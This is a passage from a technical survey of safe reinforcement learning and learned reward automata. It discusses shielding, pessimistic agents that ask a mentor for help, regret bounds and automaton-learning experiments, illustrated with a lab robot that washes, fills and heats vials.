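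Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger guarantee in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They use sampled data to build a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence, and prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under every model in the set. In their experiments, the agent earned more reward as the number of samples grew, because the set of models shrank. However, according to Brorholt and colleagues, the method collects its data beforehand, so it offers no protection during data collection.

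### Pessimism about events without precedent

An agent can't learn from data alone whether an untried action is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. It may miss the high reward if it avoids untried actions, or get stuck with the low reward if it tries them.

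They group earlier theoretical work by the assumption it uses to avoid this problem. Most of it assumes that the agent can recover from every error. Some assumes that the agent already knows enough to stay safe, for example because it has a safe policy. Only a few papers let the agent ask for help. In the vial lab, these assumptions correspond to a cupboard full of spare hotplates, a set of correct demonstrations, and a technician the agent can call over.

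Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a cautious agent that also receives help. The agent has many models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, then follows the plan with the best worst-case expected result across those models.

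Earlier, a vial learner gave probabilities of 0.5 to the optional-fill rule, 0.3 to the true rule and 0.2 to the either-order rule. If these rules are the agent's models and $\beta=0.6$, the agent considers only the first two. Heating an empty vial (*wh*) earns nothing under the true rule, so its worst result is 0. The agent chooses *wfh*, which is worth 0.81 under both rules. It would choose *wh* only if the probability of the optional-fill rule rose above $\beta$. With $\beta=0.99$, the threshold is 99%, compared with 95% under the minimum-regret criterion.

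The difference is greater when the filling valve fails and *wfh* is impossible. The minimum-regret agent heats an empty vial once the optional-fill rule is more likely than not. The pessimistic agent leaves the vial alone or calls the technician.

The main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as heating a clean, empty vial. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time unless the mentor chose the action:

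$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The number $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

As long as $E$ has not happened, both models predict every observation equally well, so no experience can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models that the agent considers. The worst result of any plan that causes $E$ is then 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan, and if every plan has a worst result of 0, it asks the mentor. (Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so only imagined disasters have this value.)

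The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$. If it is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999$. But the designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. The agent's models only have to be rich enough to detect the event, and the mentor must not cause it.

The guarantee applies equally to harmless events. The technician has never done a third wash or heated an empty vial, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids each until the technician has done it. The agent is then as restricted as a robot that keeps to the prefix tree, except that it can ask for help when it leaves the tree.

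The agent asks the technician more often when it thinks the technician might earn much more than its own cautious plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking falls to zero over time and that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor. It may also earn more. For example, if the technician washes once or twice at random, the agent can settle on washing once, which is quicker and which the technician has done before.

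Both results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes. Their agent also cannot be computed except with very simple sets of models. They cite experiments in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome, without a parameter like $\beta$ to exclude unlikely outcomes, did more harm than good.

### How often the agent must ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how much help an agent needs from a mentor to avoid catastrophe. Learning theory usually adds up an agent's losses and calls the agent successful if its average loss per step shrinks to zero. But an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. They therefore multiply the chances across steps and require that the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approach the mentor's.

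They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes are impossible and the learner sees the right answer after every guess. Both the gap between agent and mentor and the rate of asking then shrink to zero.

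A limit on the number of states gives the robot such a class. With three kinds of event and at most five states, including the trap, fewer than $10^{12}$ automata could decide which traces are permitted. In the ordinary setting, a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining automata makes at most 39 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. As before, the limit must be high enough for the class to include the technician's actual rule.

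Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments where the agent can't undo its actions and never returns to the start. Their guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Cutting the bound on the average loss to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps when $n = 1$, and $10^{22}$ times as many when $n = 10$.

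Both papers also assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar situations. The agent then needs to ask only when a situation is unlike any that the mentor has already handled, which requires a suitable measure of similarity. For traces, the obvious measure is the number of events that must be inserted or deleted to turn one trace into another. The trace *fwh* is two changes away from *wfh*, and *wwwwfh* is three. A robot that asked for help only when a trace was more than two changes from a familiar one would call the technician about the extra washes but heat the rinsed vial without asking.

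## Learning speed and the cost of never generalising

A robot that acts only on orderings it has already seen has to learn every new ordering separately. How much this slows learning depends on what the robot does with the extra automaton states and what it does when its automaton has no state for a trace.

### From automaton states to product states

Suppose the vial robot's environment has 100 states. The true rule has five automaton states, counting the trap, which gives 500 product states. A prefix tree that holds every trace of at most four events has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, which gives 12,100. With five actions, the robot has 2,500 values to estimate with the true rule and 60,500 with the prefix tree.

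In the simplest algorithm Toro Icarte and colleagues describe, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning on the product and updates one of these values per step. By this count, the tree makes learning about 24 times slower.

The penalty is larger for some algorithms. R-MAX explores by treating any rarely tried action as if it led to the highest possible reward. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) lists a bound for R-MAX on the full product that grows with $|S|^2|A||Q|^2$, where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|Q|$ are the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states. Going from 5 machine states to 121 multiplies this bound by about 586.

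Much of this effort is unnecessary, because moving the arm from the sink to the filling station works the same way in every automaton state. The agent can learn the movements once and reuse them. The 2025 paper's algorithm learns the movements separately in this way. When the agent was also given the reward machine in advance, it needed about a hundredth as many samples as the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousandth.

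Bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with always following the best policy, show how far such sharing can go. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) studies machines whose transitions are random. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that grows only with $\log T$, one of its bounds after $T$ steps is

$$D^{\times}\left(\sqrt{O^2AT}+\sqrt{Q\,T\textstyle\sum_q E_q}\right).$$

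Here $O$ is the number of observations, $A$ the number of actions, $Q$ the number of machine states and $E_q$ the number of events that can occur in machine state $q$. The factor $D^{\times}$ measures how long it can take to get from one product state to another. The first term accounts for learning the environment, and the second for learning the machine's transitions. The two terms are added, not multiplied.

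With 100 observations, five actions and three possible events in every machine state, the expression in brackets is about $232\sqrt{T}$ for a machine with five states and $433\sqrt{T}$ for the tree with 121. If $D^{\times}$ is the same for both, the tree's bound is less than twice as large.

For episodes of fixed length $H$, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) proves a bound whose main term is proportional to $\sqrt{HOAT}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't depend on the number of machine states. This makes sense if the agent already knows where each event leads in the machine, because it then only has to learn the environment.

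So extra states slow learning only slightly if the agent shares its experience among them. However, these bounds don't include the episodes an agent uses to find a suitable automaton, and sharing can't help with a trace for which the automaton has no state.

An automaton's size also affects how long its errors can go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem required episodes whose length grows exponentially with the number of environment states. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a much smaller bound. If a learned machine and the true one disagree on any event sequence that the environment allows, they disagree on one no longer than the product of the numbers of states in the environment, the true machine and the learned machine. The proof cuts loops out of long sequences, as Shehab and colleagues' does.

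For ten environment states and two four-state machines, the new bound is 160 steps, compared with 10,239 under the old one. On a grid of 108 squares, it is 1,728 steps instead of more than $10^{33}$. If the learned machine has 121 states, the new bound for the ten-state environment rises to 4,840 steps, so an agent with a larger machine may need longer episodes to reveal its mistakes.

### Learning curves with learned automata

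The first learning curves for this kind of agent date from 2019, when Xu and colleagues compared JIRP with two agents that had no automaton. One used Q-learning with an extra bit for each kind of event, recording whether it had happened yet. The other used hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy chooses the next event to aim for and a low-level policy carries out the moves. The table shows averages over ten runs, and the last two rows each combine four tasks.

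| Setting | Steps JIRP needed to reach the best policy | Both comparison agents |
|---|---|---|
| Driving under right-of-way rules | 100,000 | Reward near zero after 2 million steps |
| Office errands | 150,000 | 60% of the best reward after 200,000 steps |
| Gathering and building, as in Minecraft | 400,000 | 50% of the best reward after 600,000 steps |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% for the last row.)

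The extra bits probably fail in the driving task because the car must stop for exactly one time unit at every intersection on an ordinary road. After the first stop, the bit for stopping stays on and gives no further information. In the vial lab, the bits would be the same after *wf* and *fw*, so a robot that has just rinsed its sample away would look up the same values as one that is ready to heat.

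These results are good evidence that an agent learns faster with a learned automaton than without one. They are weaker evidence about which automaton to choose, because JIRP's machines came from a state-merging program that doesn't guarantee the fewest states, and no agent in the comparison used a more specific automaton.

In 2020, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared agents that learned their automata with agents given handwritten ones. In most tasks, the two learned at a similar speed. The main exceptions were tasks whose smallest automaton has seven or eight states, because the search for the automaton often ran out of time. The next table covers ten tasks on a 39 by 39 grid, where the agent gathers materials and takes them to workstations.

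| Task | States in the smallest automaton | Traces needed | Total search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps in a fixed order (four tasks) | 3 | 4 to 5 | under 1 second |
| Two materials in either order, then a workstation (two tasks) | 5 | about 16 | 2 seconds |
| Get gold | 6 | 31 | 1 minute |
| Make a bed | 7 | 37 | 36 minutes |
| Make an axe | 7 | 47 | 50 minutes |
| Get a gem | 8 | 117 | 103 minutes |

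The last three rows are too favourable because they leave out the runs in which a single search took more than two hours. That happened in 5 of 20 runs for the bed, 4 for the axe and 9 for the gem.

The search for an automaton is harder when the agent may complete parts of a task in any order. In another set of tests, the agent had to touch moving coloured balls. Touching red, green and blue in that order takes a four-state automaton, which the learner found in 3.7 seconds on average. If the agent may touch blue at any point, the smallest automaton has six states and the search took 129.5 seconds. The agent did not learn the fixed-order task any faster, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute this to that task having fewer ways to earn the reward.

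*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) later tested how far such searches scale. Programs from five related projects were run on traces from a three-state task on a 3 by 3 grid, and none learned the automaton. A SAT-based learner found the three-state and four-state automata but timed out on a five-state one after 150,000 seconds, nearly 42 hours.

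An oversized machine also takes longer to compute. Wu and colleagues' program took seven and a half hours to produce the 218-state reward machine mentioned earlier, while their full method took seven minutes on the same 1,000 traces. They trained an agent only with the small machines, so the 218-state machine's effect on learning speed is unknown.

### A third wash

Suppose the lab replaces its sink with a weaker one that runs three washes whenever the robot inserts a vial. Vials now need three washes, and the robot normally succeeds with *wwwfh*.

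The four-state automaton needs no change because the second and third washes loop at the washed state, where the robot has already learned to reach the filling station and the hotplate. The 1-reversible learner found the same automaton from two demonstrations, so a robot that uses it performs equally well.

The seven-state prefix tree has no arrow for the third wash, so it predicts no reward in any episode and the robot moves at random. If the robot receives the true reward when it happens to succeed, the tree gains three nodes, for *www*, *wwwf* and *wwwfh*, which add 300 product states. The same happens again when the lab installs a sink that runs four washes.

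Extra rewards for progress, which usually speed up learning, make this worse. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define $\Phi(u)$ as the number of automaton states minus the distance from state $u$ to success, and give the agent an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$ for moving from $u$ to $u'$. Under the four-state vial automaton with $\gamma=0.9$, the extra reward is 0.8 for the first wash, 0.7 for the fill, 0.6 for the heating and $-0.2$ for each unnecessary wash. If no path leads from a state to success, the distance is infinite, and their program replaces it with a very large number such as a million. If the prefix tree sends a third wash to the trap state, the robot receives an extra reward of about $-900{,}000$ for that wash.

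### Five errands in any order

At the end of the day, the robot has five errands, such as emptying the waste and refilling the water, and may do them in any order. There are 5! = 120 orderings. A prefix tree that holds all of them has

$$1+5+20+60+120+120=326$$

nodes. An automaton that records which errands are done needs one state for each set of finished errands, or $2^5=32$. With 100 environment states, this makes 32,600 product states for the tree and 3,200 for the automaton. For ten errands, the tree has 9,864,101 nodes and the automaton 1,024 states.

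The tree also needs far more data, because it accepts an ordering only after someone has demonstrated it. If the technician picks orderings at random, seeing all 120 takes about 644 demonstrations on average.

Minimising states doesn't find the 32-state automaton at first either. Suppose the learner has all 120 orderings as successes and their incomplete beginnings as traces that were not yet successes. A six-state automaton that counts to five events fits this record, and no smaller one does. A robot that follows it may do the nearest errand five times. If the robot receives the true reward, it learns that this was wrong, but it may need many such failures before the automaton grows from six states to 32.

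With $k=0$, Angluin's learner merges any two histories that have a completion in common, but it can still fail to learn that order doesn't matter. If the technician demonstrates every ordering of three errands *a*, *b* and *c* except *cba*, the learned automaton rejects *cba*.

1. The five accepting states merge.
2. The histories *ab* and *ba* can both finish with *c*, so they merge. So do *ac* and *ca*, which can both finish with *b*.
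3. The history *bc* can finish with *a*, but nobody has demonstrated *cb*, so *bc* has nothing to merge with.
4. No other merges follow. The automaton has eight states, one for each set of finished errands.

These are exactly the states of the correct automaton, but the arrow for *b* after *c* is missing, so the learner rejects *cba*. A higher $k$ doesn't help, because it only allows fewer merges. With the vial, merging created a loop for washing, but no errand occurs twice in a demonstration, so no merge creates a loop here. The learner generalises over repetition, as it did with the vial, but not over the order of the three errands.

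With four errands and $k=0$, the learner can infer some orderings. Suppose the technician demonstrates all 24 orderings except *abcd*. The histories *ab* and *ba* share the finish *dc*, so with $k=0$ they must share every finish. Since *cd* completes the task after *ba*, it must also do so after *ab*, and the learner accepts *abcd*. With $k=1$, the two histories stay apart because they end in different events, and the learner needs all 24 demonstrations. The vial task needed $k=1$ to keep the washing step, so the setting that protects the vial also prevents the learner from inferring the missing ordering.

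Even with $k=0$, learning a task with five errands takes at least 30 demonstrations, because the correct automaton has 30 arrows from states with two finished errands to states with three, and each demonstration uses only one of them.

A designer who knows that order doesn't matter can give the robot one bit of memory per errand. Xu and colleagues gave their first comparison agent this memory, and for errands it is the same as the 32-state automaton. But the record doesn't show which tasks are like the errands and which are like the vial.

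### Noisy rewards

Noise can make a learner that prefers few states memorise. Suppose *wfh* earned 0.97, *wwfh* earned 1.02 and *wwwfh* earned 0.99, and the differences come from an imprecise scale. Even the smallest machine that reproduces these rewards exactly must remember the number of washes until the heating, so it needs a separate washed state and filled state for each number, much like the prefix tree. If rewards may differ from the prediction by up to 0.05, one washed state and one filled state are enough.

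In the 2025 version of their paper, Corazza and colleagues measured the effect in two simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. In the first, the ore delivery task described earlier, JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time, while the method that tolerates noise learned the best policy. In a version of the task without noise, the two methods did equally well.

They also tried averaging out the noise by having the agent repeat each surprising trace several times and pass the average rewards to JIRP's exact learner. In the mining task, this agent repeated each trace 20 times and learned more slowly than the agent with the tolerant method, which doesn't need repeated traces. In the second task, a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, the averaging agent rarely managed to produce the same trace again and got stuck collecting even five samples.

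### Orderings that come from the building

An automaton can also record facts about the place where the agent trained. Suppose the only route to the hotplate passes a barcode reader that logs an event *b*. Every successful trace looks like *wfbh*, and both the prefix tree and the $k$-reversible learner include *b* as a required step. If the lab moves the robot to a room without a reader, the automaton rejects every trace the robot can produce, although the task hasn't changed.

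Abate and colleagues prove that a learner can't always avoid this mistake. In their example, the agent always crosses one labelled square just before it reaches the rewarded one, so it can't learn from any amount of experience in that environment whether the first square matters.

Their remedy is to prefer the automaton that uses the fewest kinds of event. For each kind, the learner

1. assumes that the event makes no difference,
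2. merges the states that it connects, and
3. keeps the change if the new automaton still gives the right verdict on every recorded trace.

This removes the barcode reader. But if the vial record lacks the failure *fh*, it also removes washing, because merging the start with the washed state then contradicts nothing in the record. The method also keeps an event if it matters anywhere in the task, even where the building alone causes it. Abate and colleagues expect the simplified automata to transfer better to new environments, but their experiments measure running time, not transfer.

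Varying the environment during training is a safer remedy. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained each agent on 50 random office layouts, or 100 for the larger grid, partly because a single layout can hide the need for a step. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee, for example, the learned automaton may leave out the coffee step. With varied layouts, the learner can detect this error from traces that reach the office without coffee. Varied layouts would also show that the barcode reader is unnecessary, because some successful traces would lack it.

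### What relearning costs

As in the cookie task, a smallest automaton can store too little information to help the agent learn. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider an office in which an event occurs whenever the agent achieves its goal, so the smallest automaton changes state only on that event. A buzzer that sounded after every success would have the same effect in the vial lab.

More often, the smallest automaton is wrong at first and the agent has to replace it. When this happens, those of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' agents that learn one policy per automaton state reset all their *q* values, as the basic version of JIRP does. In one run of the coffee task, such an agent received a new automaton around episode 300 and needed more episodes to recover than an agent that kept part of what it had learned.

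That second agent learned a separate policy for reaching each event and a higher-level policy for choosing among them. When its automaton changed, it had to relearn only the higher-level policy. The vial robot could likewise keep its skills of washing, filling and heating however often its automaton changed. Agents that store past experiences and relearn from them also seem to forget less. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found little sign of forgetting in the task with moving balls, and they think the stored experiences explain it.

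JIRP's shortcut of carrying over *q* tables works only between exactly equivalent states. Suppose the vial robot's automaton rewards *wh*, and the robot replaces it with the true rule. Before the task is done, no state in the old automaton makes the same predictions as any state in the new one, so the robot has nothing useful to copy.

This rough calculation assumes that learning time is proportional to the number of product states and that the robot loses everything it has learned each time it replaces its automaton. Learning with one five-state automaton then takes 500 units of time, and learning with the 121-node tree takes 12,100. The smallest-automaton learner is faster if it replaces its automaton at most 23 times, and slower if it does so more often.

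With real numbers, the calculation could go either way. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner needed 4 or 5 traces for the simplest grid tasks and 117 for the gem task, and each trace can trigger a replacement. But an agent usually abandons a wrong automaton long before it finishes learning with it, so a replacement often sets learning back less than the calculation assumes. Rewards for progress also helped in the office tasks, because the agents met their counterexamples earlier and had fewer replacements late in training.

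The prefix tree has an advantage when the robot succeeds in a new way. The tree gains a branch and keeps all its old nodes, so the robot can keep the values attached to them. The robot may have to raise some of those values, because the new branch can offer a quicker way to finish.

None of the experiments described here compares a prefix tree, a $k$-reversible automaton and a smallest automaton on the same agent. Xu and colleagues compare learned automata with no automaton, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compare them with handwritten ones, and Corazza and colleagues compare ways of handling noise. A direct test would have to count failed episodes and replacements as well as the steps each agent needs to reach the best policy, because using the smallest automaton means fewer product states but possibly more time lost to replacements.
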